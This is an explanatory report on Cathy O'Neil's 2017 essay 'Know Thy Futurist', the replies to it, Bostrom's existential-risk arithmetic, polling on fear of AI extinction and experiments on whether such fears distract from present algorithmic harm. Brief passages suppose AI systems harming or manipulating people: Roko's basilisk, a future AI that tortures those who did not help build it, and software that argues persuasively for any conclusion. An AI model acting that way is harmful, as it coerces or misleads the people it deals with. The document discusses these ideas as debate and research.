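# Cathy O'Neil's "Know Thy Futurist" and her view of AI extinction risk, 2017 to 2026

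## What O'Neil argued in 2017, and where she was coming from

On 4 October 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil published the essay "Know Thy Futurist" in Boston Review, an American magazine of politics and ideas. She sorted the people who theorize about technology's future into four types and explained their views largely by their money, sex, race and ambitions. She complained that most of them were talking about science fiction while ordinary algorithms were already filtering job applicants and lengthening prison sentences. O'Neil also had a Bloomberg View column that day, about the hack of the credit bureau Equifax, as she noted that morning in *Essays* (2017), a post on her blog mathbabe. Readers sometimes mistake the Boston Review essay for a Bloomberg View column.

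O'Neil uses "futurist" to mean anyone who spends serious time, paid or unpaid, forming theories about society's future. This includes staff at Google, IBM, Ford and the US Department of Defense, hobbyists on internet forums, and O'Neil herself. She admits that mocking futurists is fun, but she thinks people should take them seriously because they have money, political influence and access to the algorithms that run much of daily life.

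### From number theory to algorithm audits

O'Neil had wanted to be a mathematics professor since she was 13 or 14. In a January 2012 interview for Frontline's *The Financial Crisis*, she said part of the appeal was that an answer in mathematics is either right or wrong. She earned a doctorate in number theory at Harvard, spent five years at MIT and became an assistant professor at Barnard College in New York. In 2007 she left to work as a "quant" at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. There she used statistics to predict the prices of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something such as crude oil at a later date.

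The financial crisis arrived about a year later, but her colleagues' attitude bothered O'Neil as much as the crash did. She told Frontline they assumed that smart people had the right to take advantage of everyone else, and gave pension funds as an example. Many large funds have rules requiring them to hold certain assets at the end of each quarter, so a quant can guess what they are about to buy, buy it first and take some of the savers' money. Traders called this "dumb money". O'Neil was working on something similar when she decided she couldn't go on, and she left in May 2009.

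She moved to RiskMetrics, which measured risk for banks, and concluded that the banks, which the government had just bailed out, did not care what was in the firm's reports. In a talk summarized in the Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O’Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), she described mathematics in finance as a "shield for corrupt practices". In her view, people stop asking questions because they both fear and trust formulas.

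O'Neil left finance entirely in early 2011. (In her book she leaves out RiskMetrics and says she quit the hedge fund that year.) She started mathbabe, joined Occupy Wall Street, the economic justice protest that began that September, and ran a weekly group on banking reform at Columbia University. She also took a job as a data scientist at an internet start-up, predicting purchases on the travel site Expedia so that advertisers could target likely buyers. The work seemed fairly harmless to her until a visiting venture capitalist said he never wanted to see another advertisement for the University of Phoenix, a for-profit college, because it was "not for people like me". O'Neil understood him to be looking forward to an internet sorted by class, with opportunities for people at the top and predatory offers for people at the bottom.

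O'Neil recalled in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O’Neil* (2026) that her Occupy colleagues got her asking who holds power and whom bias usually hurts. She asked those questions about her own job, which led to her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published in the fall of 2016. That October she founded O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). An algorithmic audit tests whether an automated system, in a given use, works and treats groups of people fairly. According to Amstat News' *Cathy O’Neil* (2023), the firm's mission is to develop standards for such audits, especially for fairness toward people whom discrimination law protects.

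### What makes an algorithm dangerous

In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016, paperback 2017), O'Neil condemns models that combine opacity, scale and damage, which the Los Angeles Times (2016) described as scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm. By July 2026, on the podcast, she was calling an algorithm terrifying when it is secret, when nobody in particular is responsible for checking whether it is right, and when people have no choice about using it. This list omits scale, but its newer items were already in the book, where she objects that people cannot appeal against a score. Neither list includes mathematical sophistication, and some of the worst systems she knows of are questionnaires with the points added up.

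One of these is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, or LSI-R, a long form that prisoners fill out and that American prisons have used since 1995 to estimate a convict's risk of reoffending. O'Neil doesn't object to a question about prior convictions, but the form also covers the prisoner's first involvement with the police and the criminal records of friends and relatives. She cites a 2013 study by the New York Civil Liberties Union, which found that black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 percent of the city's population but 40.6 percent of the people whom police stopped and frisked, and that more than 90 percent of those stopped were innocent. A question about early contact with the police therefore partly measures where the police go. The form has no question about race, but O'Neil thinks other questions largely stand in for one.

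Answers that correlate strongly with reoffending earn more points, and the total places the prisoner at high, medium or low risk. Rhode Island used the scores only to choose prisoners for programs meant to keep them from reoffending. Judges in Idaho and Colorado used them to guide sentencing, and O'Neil sees a loop in that use. A man from a poor, heavily policed neighborhood scores high, gets a longer sentence, spends more years among criminals and comes out with worse job prospects. If he then commits another crime, it counts as confirmation of the model's prediction.

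The LSI-R meets all three of her conditions. Most prisoners do not learn their scores and cannot see how their answers produced them. At least 21 states used the tool. It can also lengthen a sentence because of facts, such as a brother's record, that a court would not let a prosecutor raise. In this report, "algorithmic harm" means damage of this sort, done to people by automated scoring or decision systems. O'Neil grants that risk scores make sentencing more consistent and shorten some sentences. In a post of 6 January 2017, she wanted to fix such models rather than "trash them altogether".

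### Earlier brushes with the singularity

O'Neil had been writing about futurists for longer than she had been auditing algorithms. She was provoked by the idea of the singularity, a supposed point at which technology improves so fast that it transforms life in unpredictable ways. In most versions, this happens because machines take over the work of improving technology. ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity*, for instance, places it at the point when computers acquire intelligence and begin designing their own actions.

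In January 2013, soon after Google hired the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected to live forever, O'Neil wrote *Singularity Institute and Google* on her blog, mathbabe. The Singularity Institute, which soon afterwards became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a nonprofit that worked on making a self-improving AI do what humans want. O'Neil picked out a line by its director, Luke Muehlhauser, that a "philanthropic banker" can do more good than a charity worker, and found a creepy elitism in it. "I believe in incentives", she wrote, and she asked what would happen if people who believed in the singularity also controlled a powerful company. Whether the singularity would ever come was "irrelevant to me", she wrote. She suggested, half seriously, that it had already happened, because the financial system baffled everyone, as something much smarter than people would.

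A reader named Patrick, who knew some of the people involved, objected in the comments that O'Neil had grouped together people who disagreed. Kurzweil thought the arrival of superhuman machines was inevitable and benign, while Muehlhauser's side thought it was probable and possibly disastrous. Her 2017 taxonomy separates them by this disagreement.

O'Neil also discussed Kurzweil in an undated Bloomberg View column, quoted on the *Cathy O'Neil* page of the blog Afflictor. He had talked of loading whole novels into the brain, and she was not sure "we should readily embrace" the prospect. Her writing about futurists for Bloomberg may be the source of the confusion over the 2017 essay. On 12 May 2017 she wrote about the Israeli historian Yuval Harari, whose *Homo Deus* describes humans merging with technology and eventually colonizing space, with people alive today potentially among the last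 of *Homo sapiens*. O'Neil hoped this was "more of a cautionary tale than a roadmap", so she was already treating a forecast as a proposal that people might refuse five months before the essay.

### Two axes, four groups

O'Neil sorts futurists into four groups along two axes. The first axis is how far they believe in a singularity, which she defines loosely as a moment when technology improves at such an exponential rate that it brings a fundamental "shift of existence". She counts both computers that wake up and humans who fuse with machines. The second axis is worry, meaning whether they are excited or scared when they theorize about the future. She adds that excited and scared futurists hardly think about the same technologies.

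| Group | Singularity? | Worried? | Whom she names | What moves them, on her account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried believers | Yes | No | Ray Kurzweil; the Seasteaders, libertarians who want self-governing floating cities; Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, as investors in longevity | More wealth, and escape from death and disease |
| Worried believers | Yes | Yes | Eliezer Yudkowsky and the LessWrong forum; effective altruists; Nick Bostrom's institute; Elon Musk, loosely | Dystopian science fiction read in youth, and a taste for abstract calculation |
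| Technoutopianists | Not their subject | No | Alida Draudt of the credit card company Capital One; Steve Jobs as "patron saint" | Speaking fees, fame, the approval of the very rich |
| Worried nonbelievers | No | Yes | Herself | Concern about algorithms already in use |

O'Neil is hardest on the unworried believers. She puts them in the top 0.1 percent by wealth and describes them as mostly young or middle-aged white men from Silicon Valley companies, venture capital firms and hedge funds, who "learned to think of themselves as deeply clever". She described her colleagues at D. E. Shaw to Frontline in similar terms. The unworried believers start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors in a circuit doubles about every two years, and expect exponential growth in everything else. Since they have never known oppression, she writes, the thought of hardware in their brains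 does not frighten them. She calls their mistake the "I win" blind spot, the belief that a system that works for them must be good.

The worried believers are also mostly men, though they include more women. They try to estimate the probability that machines become self-aware and things go wrong, which O'Neil calls "small (but positive!)". She likes the early advice of Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, to reason well and avoid bias, but thinks he and his followers then got lost in probability calculations and bizarre thought experiments. Her favorite is Roko's basilisk, named after the forum member who invented it. In it, a future superintelligent AI tortures everyone who imagined it but did not help create it, so just hearing the idea puts a person in danger. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, which made people more curious.

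O'Neil puts effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, in the same group. She credits its members with enormous international donations but objects that suffering is hard to quantify. She is more critical of the part of the movement that prioritizes existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. She describes these risks as "unlikely futuristic events", though the usual definition leaves open how likely they are. She quotes a claim from the website of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) is worth more than a hundred billion times a billion human lives (10²⁰). The reasoning multiplies the reduction in probability by the number of lives at stake, so the claim needs a future that could hold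 about 10⁴⁰ people.

Musk's wealth and power would place him with the unworried believers, but O'Neil says she will "shove" him in with the worried ones because he sometimes attends effective altruist events and had been warning that computers might start a third world war. She adds that a cynic might suspect he hopes to sell his services as mediator between humans and the superintelligence. She is kinder about the worried group as a whole, calling them "fundamentally sympathetic figures", though "woefully simplistic" about the problems people have now.

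O'Neil describes technoutopianists as salespeople who are not very rich but would like to be. They turn the latest idea, such as Bitcoin, into paid speeches for oligarchs. She notes that this group has more women than the worried believers, but she doesn't count that as progress. Draudt had told a conference that her work was finding "positive futures" for Capital One to bring about, and O'Neil doubts that this means free credit for everyone. She argues that technoutopianists make one particular future feel settled by repeating their predictions often enough.

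The worried nonbelievers have "no money and not much influence". Most are women, gay men and people of color, and O'Neil says the new data science institutes have little room for them because their objections get in the way of commercial goals. They worry about personality tests that screen out qualified applicants and risk scores that lead judges to give longer sentences, both examples from her book. She also accuses Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, of a sleight of hand. LeCun had distinguished AI from mere algorithms, noting that playing Go counted as AI until a machine-learning program beat the best human player. O'Neil replies that this usage lets people talk about AI without ever discussing what is already happening, including what Facebook's own algorithm does to democracy.

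O'Neil sorts futurists into groups "however unscientifically", with no survey or count behind them. Her reason is political. She expects a struggle over whose story of the future to fight for, and thinks it helps to know who is telling each one. Her portraits still supply a motive argument, that a forecast deserves less trust because of who makes it and what they gain from it. Her complaint about science fiction is a distraction argument, that concern with existential risk takes attention away from harm happening now. Critics soon challenged her reasoning, beginning with the blogger Scott Alexander five days later in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (Slate Star Codex, 2017).

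Near the end, O'Neil partly withdraws the taxonomy. She writes that it amuses her but doesn't matter to the average person, who will not care whether a superintelligent AI or the Starbucks scheduling system keeps them in "wage slavery". To the person being judged by the machine, either one looks like old-fashioned power. The worst case she imagines is "e-capitalism" continuing with ever larger tools and no skeptics among the elite, rather than a vindictive AI.

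## Does it matter who is making the forecast?

O'Neil scatters her motive argument across several portraits and never assembles it. Put together, it would go like this:

1. Most people who expect a singularity are well-off white men.
2. People who have never known oppression misjudge which dangers matter.
3. Many people who expect a singularity have something to sell.
4. So their forecasts deserve little weight.

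In the Boston Review essay, O'Neil applies the premise about well-off white men only to the unworried believers, such as Kurzweil. She says that most of the worried believers, such as Yudkowsky, are men, but she doesn't mention their race, and she mentions only Musk's wealth.

Her remark about oppression is also about the unworried believers. To apply it to the worried believers, a reader has to turn it into a general rule that privileged people fear danger too little. Even then it works badly against them, because they are already afraid. The argument would be better suited by a different rule, that people with no ordinary troubles worry about exotic ones. O'Neil hints at this when she writes that very rich futurists concentrate on death and disease because nothing else can threaten them.

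O'Neil promises early on to show what product each group is "peddling". The technoutopianists are her clearest case, but she says they don't talk about the singularity. Musk "always has something to sell", including a ticket to Mars. She names no product for Yudkowsky or effective altruists.

She never states the conclusion. But she calls futurists' predictions silly-sounding and "overtly religious", and many readers will draw it for themselves.

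### Scott Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander certainly did. In his Slate Star Codex reply of 9 October 2017, he compared the essay to a Jack Chick tract, one of the evangelical comic pamphlets that attack other religions. He complained that O'Neil describes everyone's class, race, sex and supposed sexual insecurities in loving detail and never asks whether their beliefs are true. As he reconstructs her reasoning, three of the four groups are wrong because many of their members are white men who have never been oppressed. The remaining group consists mostly of women, gay men and people of color, so it must be right, and there will be no singularity. (He had two further objections, about aims the groups share and about what a singularity would mean for the average person, which bear on the distraction argument.)

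His reconstruction is only partly fair. O'Neil applies the line about oppression only to the believers who aren't worried. The one working technoutopianist she names, Alida Draudt, was speaking at a conference for lesbians in technology, so she doesn't fit his summary well. O'Neil describes the makeup of her own group to explain why it has so little influence, not to prove that the group is right. She also doesn't conclude that a singularity won't happen.

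Alexander also says that O'Neil finds five technologies worth worrying about, all of them forms of algorithmic bias. But two of her worries, Facebook's power over democracy and Starbucks's scheduling software, are not mainly about bias. He thinks she slipped into saying that only privileged white men could want medical breakthroughs, but her complaint was that rich futurists talk about such breakthroughs in public while investing in ways to live forever.

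But Alexander is right on the main point, that O'Neil gives no reason to think a singularity likely or unlikely. She counts twelve uses of "exponential" on the website of Singularity University, which Kurzweil started, but doesn't ask whether the growth will continue. She comes closest to an argument about the future when she writes that optimists cite chess and Go because everyone agrees on what winning means there, while success is much harder to define on a planet that is running out of clean water. This is a decent reason not to extrapolate from games to everything else, and Alexander overlooks it. But it counts against the optimists' promises, not against the danger, since a machine could be dangerous even if no one agreed on what success would look like.

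The dispute over the word "singularity" matters because it affects whom O'Neil counts as a believer. Alexander defines it as the point at which technological progress becomes almost infinitely fast and nobody can predict what comes next. O'Neil's definition is similar, but many of her examples don't fit it. Someone can invest in longer life, or in what she calls "cryogenics" (presumably cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), without believing in runaway technology. Counting such investors as believers adds rich men who may simply be afraid of dying, which makes the premise about well-off white men look truer than she has shown. Alexander took her hesitation over where to put Musk as near-proof that she was sorting people by wealth.

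Alexander's own cautionary example for futurists is Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who published a novel in 1733 about people in 1999 sending letters back in time. Madden imagined no new technology, and his letter writers were mostly still condemning Catholics. Alexander thought O'Neil had similarly used the future to carry on a quarrel of her own time.

### A defense of not listening

A more sympathetic reply came from the rationalist circle around LessWrong, the forum O'Neil had mocked. In *Defense against discourse*, which readers were discussing by 17 October 2017, Benjamin Ross Hoffman agreed with Alexander that O'Neil ignores what futurists argue, but thought she might be right to do so.

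Hoffman contrasts two ways of using words. "Scribes" use them to describe the world and will change their lives because of an argument. "Actors" use them mostly to give commands or hold a coalition together. Hoffman writes that Alexander lives among scribes, but that most people's experience is that someone who makes an abstract argument is probably playing politics. His evidence is OpenAI, which he calls the most prominent organization concerned with AI risk. In his view, practically every credible argument about that risk implied that OpenAI's original mission was exactly the wrong one, so anyone who used those arguments to predict the behavior of the people making them would have been badly mistaken.

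Hoffman also borrows an idea from two AI safety researchers, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano. They imagined software that could argue persuasively for any conclusion, so that a web browser might block sentences from untrusted sources as a precaution. Hoffman suggests that most people already live in such a world, because listening is a security risk for anyone who cannot tell a sound argument from a merely clever one, and it is safer for them to ask whether the speaker is friend or foe.

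Hoffman calls O'Neil's approach "sad but reasonable". He regrets that it's "almost a fully general defense against discourse", because a person who uses it can reject a true argument as easily as a false one. He doesn't think anyone can fix this by sneering at people who distrust arguments. People who want to be heard have to become trustworthy and find a way of showing it that requires some sacrifice, and he admits he is still working on becoming trustworthy. In the comments he adds that the core arguments for worrying about AI safety are correct, so he was defending O'Neil's right to ignore a conclusion he accepted himself.

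A commenter on O'Neil's blog objected that she is usually as reflective and willing to admit mistakes as Alexander. The commenter thought Alexander had misread the essay's purpose, which was to tell people what to think about futurists rather than about the future. Hoffman mostly agreed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed and called the essay a hit piece. He pointed out that O'Neil gives effective altruism only a few paragraphs and spends much of them on plankton and on the strangest-sounding case for existential risk. Her choice of examples supports him, because even an essay about who futurists are should give a representative picture of them.

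### Arguments and ratings

Hoffman's defense suits some claims better than others. Anyone can check the multiplication behind the Future of Humanity Institute's enormous figure for the value of reducing existential risk, and the wealth of whoever wrote it doesn't affect whether the multiplication is right. Rejecting a checkable argument because of its source is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But people often have to take a speaker's word for a claim, and then the speaker's motives are evidence about whether to believe it.

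O'Neil often cites an example from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities, and rating agencies gave many of the bundles AAA, their highest grade. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. An investor could hardly inspect thousands of mortgages, so the grade was testimony, and it was sensible to ask who had paid for it. Bayes' theorem, which O'Neil teases Yudkowsky's followers for overusing, gives the size of the discount:

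odds that the security is sound, after the rating = odds before × (chance of AAA if sound ÷ chance of AAA if unsound)

In an invented example, an investor thinks a security is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and a rating agency gives AAA to 90 percent of sound securities. If the agency gives AAA to only 10 percent of unsound ones, a sound security is 9 times as likely to get the rating, and an investor who sees AAA can be 90 percent confident that the security is sound. If fees tempt the agency to give AAA to 60 percent of unsound securities, that ratio drops to 1.5 and the investor's confidence to 60 percent. If the agency gives AAA to everything, the investor's confidence stays at 50 percent. Knowing about the fees doesn't show that a security is bad, and someone has to look at the mortgages to find that out.

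The motive argument has the same limit. Someone who decides to ignore Musk should return to their earlier view, which may not have been that extinction is unlikely. The argument is also weaker against warnings than against promises, because it's easier to see what a technology investor gains by promising abundance than by warning that the technology could kill everyone. O'Neil suggests that Musk may hope to sell his services as a mediator, but she offers no evidence for this. She also has less excuse than most people for relying on motives, because she is a mathematician who has built predictive models and can check many of the arguments herself.

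### Who worries about extinction

Some of the people O'Neil names don't fit her claims about privilege well. In a comment on Hoffman's post, Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, called her classifications made up. He noted that the wealthy people on her list were nearly all immigrants, and that Jewish futurists have some historical awareness of persecution. He overlooked Larry Page, who was born in Michigan, but Sergey Brin's family were Jews who left the Soviet Union when he was a child.

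Surveys of the public can test the idea that fear of extinction is a luxury of people without real troubles, though they can't establish who writes on LessWrong or works at an AI company. If the idea were right, poorer people and minorities should be less likely to worry. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and whether it would become more intelligent than people. It also asked roughly two-thirds of them whether AI would reinforce societal biases.

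| Group | Very concerned about AI ending humanity | Very or somewhat concerned | AI already is, or very likely will be, smarter than people | Very concerned about reinforced biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% | 45% | 32% | 33% |
| Women | 20% | 46% | 28% | 41% |
| White | 14% | 43% | 28% | 37% |
| Black | 25% | 45% | 26% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 47% | 40% | 40% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 22% | 49% | 33% | 36% |
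| $50,000 to $100,000 | 14% | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| $100,000 or more | 15% | 43% | 32% | 40% |

Strong concern about extinction was more common among Black and Hispanic respondents than among white ones, and in the lowest income group than in the others. The gap between men and women is too small to mean much, as are most of the differences once the "somewhat concerned" are included. YouGov questioned only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic people, so the figures for strong concern in those groups could easily be off by nine points either way. Still, nothing here suggests that rich white men do most of the worrying. Black respondents were also no more likely than white ones to be very concerned about bias, though O'Neil associates that worry with people of color.

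Pessimism about AI in general has a different pattern. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) found that in February 2026 women expected worse effects over the next 20 years than men did. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people and also found more pessimism about AI's future development among women (43 percent) than men (39 percent). But only 33 percent of Black and 36 percent of Hispanic respondents were pessimistic, compared with 43 percent of white respondents without a degree and 44 percent of those with one. A group can apparently be hopeful about AI overall and still include many people who are very afraid of the worst outcome.

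In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported figures of 61 and 44 percent by September 2026. O'Neil had treated extinction as the concern of a small subculture, but that concern is now more common on her own side of politics than among conservatives.

Many Americans also distrust the industry but, unlike her, are concerned about extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since these figures add up to 147 percent, at least 47 percent must hold both views, and they evidently don't see distrust of the people who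 build AI as a reason to stop fearing it.

### O'Neil's own stake

O'Neil, a former hedge fund quant with a Bloomberg column, hardly fits her own picture of the worried nonbelievers as short of money and influence, though it may be true of many of them. She also had a book to sell, as well as the services of her auditing firm, ORCAA. Companies are more likely to pay for an algorithmic audit if they believe that algorithms do harm, yet O'Neil tells readers to follow the money in other people's futurism without mentioning her firm. Auditing can also create the conflict of interest that spoiled the AAA ratings, because auditors have a reason to pass the companies that pay them.

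None of this makes her wrong about algorithms. She was criticizing them before she founded the firm, and anyone can read the questions on the LSI-R. But if readers should judge her claims about sentencing by the evidence, they should judge Yudkowsky's claims about AI the same way.

One of Alexander's readers made much the same point to O'Neil on her blog, mathbabe. On 10 October 2017, a commenter linked to Alexander's reply under her post announcing the essay. The next day someone signing as SomeSSCReader, who admired her book, wrote that an opponent could use equally irrelevant personal remarks to dismiss her case against algorithmic bias, and urged her to engage with her critics as intelligent people. A third commenter asked for a counter-reply on 12 October. None of the comments there is by O'Neil.

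## Does fear of extinction distract from harm happening now?

O'Neil also makes three claims about existential risk that don't depend on who is worrying. She presents it as something that matters only to people who multiply tiny probabilities by vast numbers. She complains that talk of it leaves out suffering already under way. And she says the average person would see no difference between a singularity and a life of losing out to algorithms.

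### Bostrom's multiplication

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches the sentence O'Neil quotes in two steps, as Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, sets them out. He begins with biological humans on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. He then asks what it would be worth to reduce the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

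10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives. The FAQ mistakenly gives ten billion. Bostrom's paper "Existential risk prevention as global priority" has the right figure, in a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes at the start of a series.

Next Bostrom adds minds that run on computers throughout the part of the universe humanity could reach. He puts their number at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length or more, and gives that estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰. The reduction in risk is now one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point:

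10⁵⁰ lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

His sentence gives only 10²⁰, which understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, and O'Neil could fairly say that this is what bothers her about such calculations.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that people have inflated these estimates. One reason may be that they assume too long a future. If humanity faced a 1 percent risk of extinction every century, it would last another 100 centuries on average. That would mean 10¹¹ future lives on Earth instead of 10¹⁶, and Bostrom's first reduction in risk would be worth 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

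But O'Neil uses the sentence to illustrate "unlikely futuristic events", when its minuscule number is the amount by which some action lowers the risk, not the likelihood of the events. Bostrom reports that people who had studied the question typically put the risk itself at 10 to 20 percent for this century, counting all causes, though he warns that these figures rely heavily on subjective judgment.

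### Eight billion people

Nobody needs computer minds or distant descendants to make the case for concern. About 8 billion people are alive now, and a 1 percent chance of killing them all is 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. ("Expected" means averaged over the possibilities. In 99 cases out of 100, nobody dies.)

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) treats AI extinction risk as an ordinary safety engineering problem. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. In 1986, the *Challenger* exploded and killed seven people after managers overruled engineers who had warned about frozen seals. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very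 crude upper limit of one in ten million, about the rate of serious accidents per airline flight. The comparison is loose, since airlines make millions of flights and can learn from a crash.

Price also considers an objection close to O'Neil's, known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He thinks this is a reasonable general worry but has little to do with AI, because AI researchers give probabilities that are "very far from tiny".

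One such estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026 he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). By the same arithmetic, that is more than 800 million expected deaths. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

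Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models low, worried about AI that might soon improve itself, and didn't explain how it would wipe people out. Because the figure rests mostly on his word, it is fair to ask about his motives. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are telling the world how important their work is and how much investment it needs. Coxon, who no longer had a job there to promote, wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that he heard executives express it in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

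If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the risk of extinction is still about 1 percent. To show that such a risk deserves little attention, O'Neil would have to argue that the probability is far lower. She didn't do so in 2017, though she has since given reasons for rejecting extinction scenarios.

### What would have to be displaced

O'Neil writes in Boston Review that there is "no need to imagine some hypothetical future of human suffering", because people are already living in it. She faults some effective altruists for worrying about existential risk instead of current suffering.

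Fear of extinction distracts from present harm only if it uses up something limited, such as public attention, research money or legislators' time, that would otherwise have gone to present harm. It might instead draw attention away from unrelated topics, such as celebrity news, or make people more suspicious of AI in general. Even where it does displace work on present harm, that is a mistake only if the displaced work mattered more, which depends partly on how likely extinction is.

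O'Neil's argument is strong when applied to donors. Asked whether people should help those who need it now, Bostrom says they should both do that and reduce existential risk, and that "perhaps the easy answer is the correct answer". But he also says that, on his figures, one might argue that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. A donor who believes this and has $1,000 to give will give all of it to preventing extinction. Still, most effective altruists would probably otherwise have given the money to global health, rather than to checking algorithms.

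Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex that the people in O'Neil's four groups are mostly allies. His main example is the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, held in California in January 2017. Its organizers were mainly interested in the distant future and superintelligence, but they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and gave the subject plenty of time. By Alexander's account, all the participants then signed principles calling for more work on both near-term and long-term problems.

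This is good evidence that the same people can hold both concerns. It is weaker evidence about resources, because signing a list of principles doesn't require committing any. Alexander's other example, a $500,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from Jed McCaleb, who founded the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, supports his argument less well. It links technology enthusiasts with people who fear superintelligence, but none of the gift went to work on bias.

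Alexander also compares AI with climate change. He says it would be odd to divide climatologists into those with wild fantasies about flooded cities and those with a sensible interest in hurricanes, since most people who worry about one worry about the other. He allows that they might disagree about whether to build seawalls now or refit power plants for a benefit in twenty years. The comparison makes the present and future problems of AI seem somewhat more connected than they are, because cutting emissions helps with both hurricanes and flooded cities, while correcting a biased hiring test does nothing to control a superintelligence.

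### Testing the effect on readers

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harm in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

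The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

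The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P is the probability that a change at least that large would arise by chance, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
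|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

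Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is clearly more than chance. The one decrease is the largest change, and O'Neil's argument would predict it. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but it disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Whatever they had read, participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

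So a few headlines about extinction don't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. The experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do, and they don't test competition for news space or track grants or bills. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may have no room that day for one about sentencing software. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the result by citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes herself says only that concern about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, treats the result as evidence against distraction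 in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

People who fear extinction may have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned about AI when the subject is closer to their own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for this.

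### The distraction argument in 2026

The best recent versions of the distraction argument are about companies and governments, which the experiments didn't test. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared in The Intercept on 14 September, after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Natasha Lennard writes that existential risk is a "highly convenient" subject for them, whether or not they believe their own warnings, because it lets them avoid the known harms of AI. She also finds the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centers and support for banning AI from classrooms were growing across party lines.

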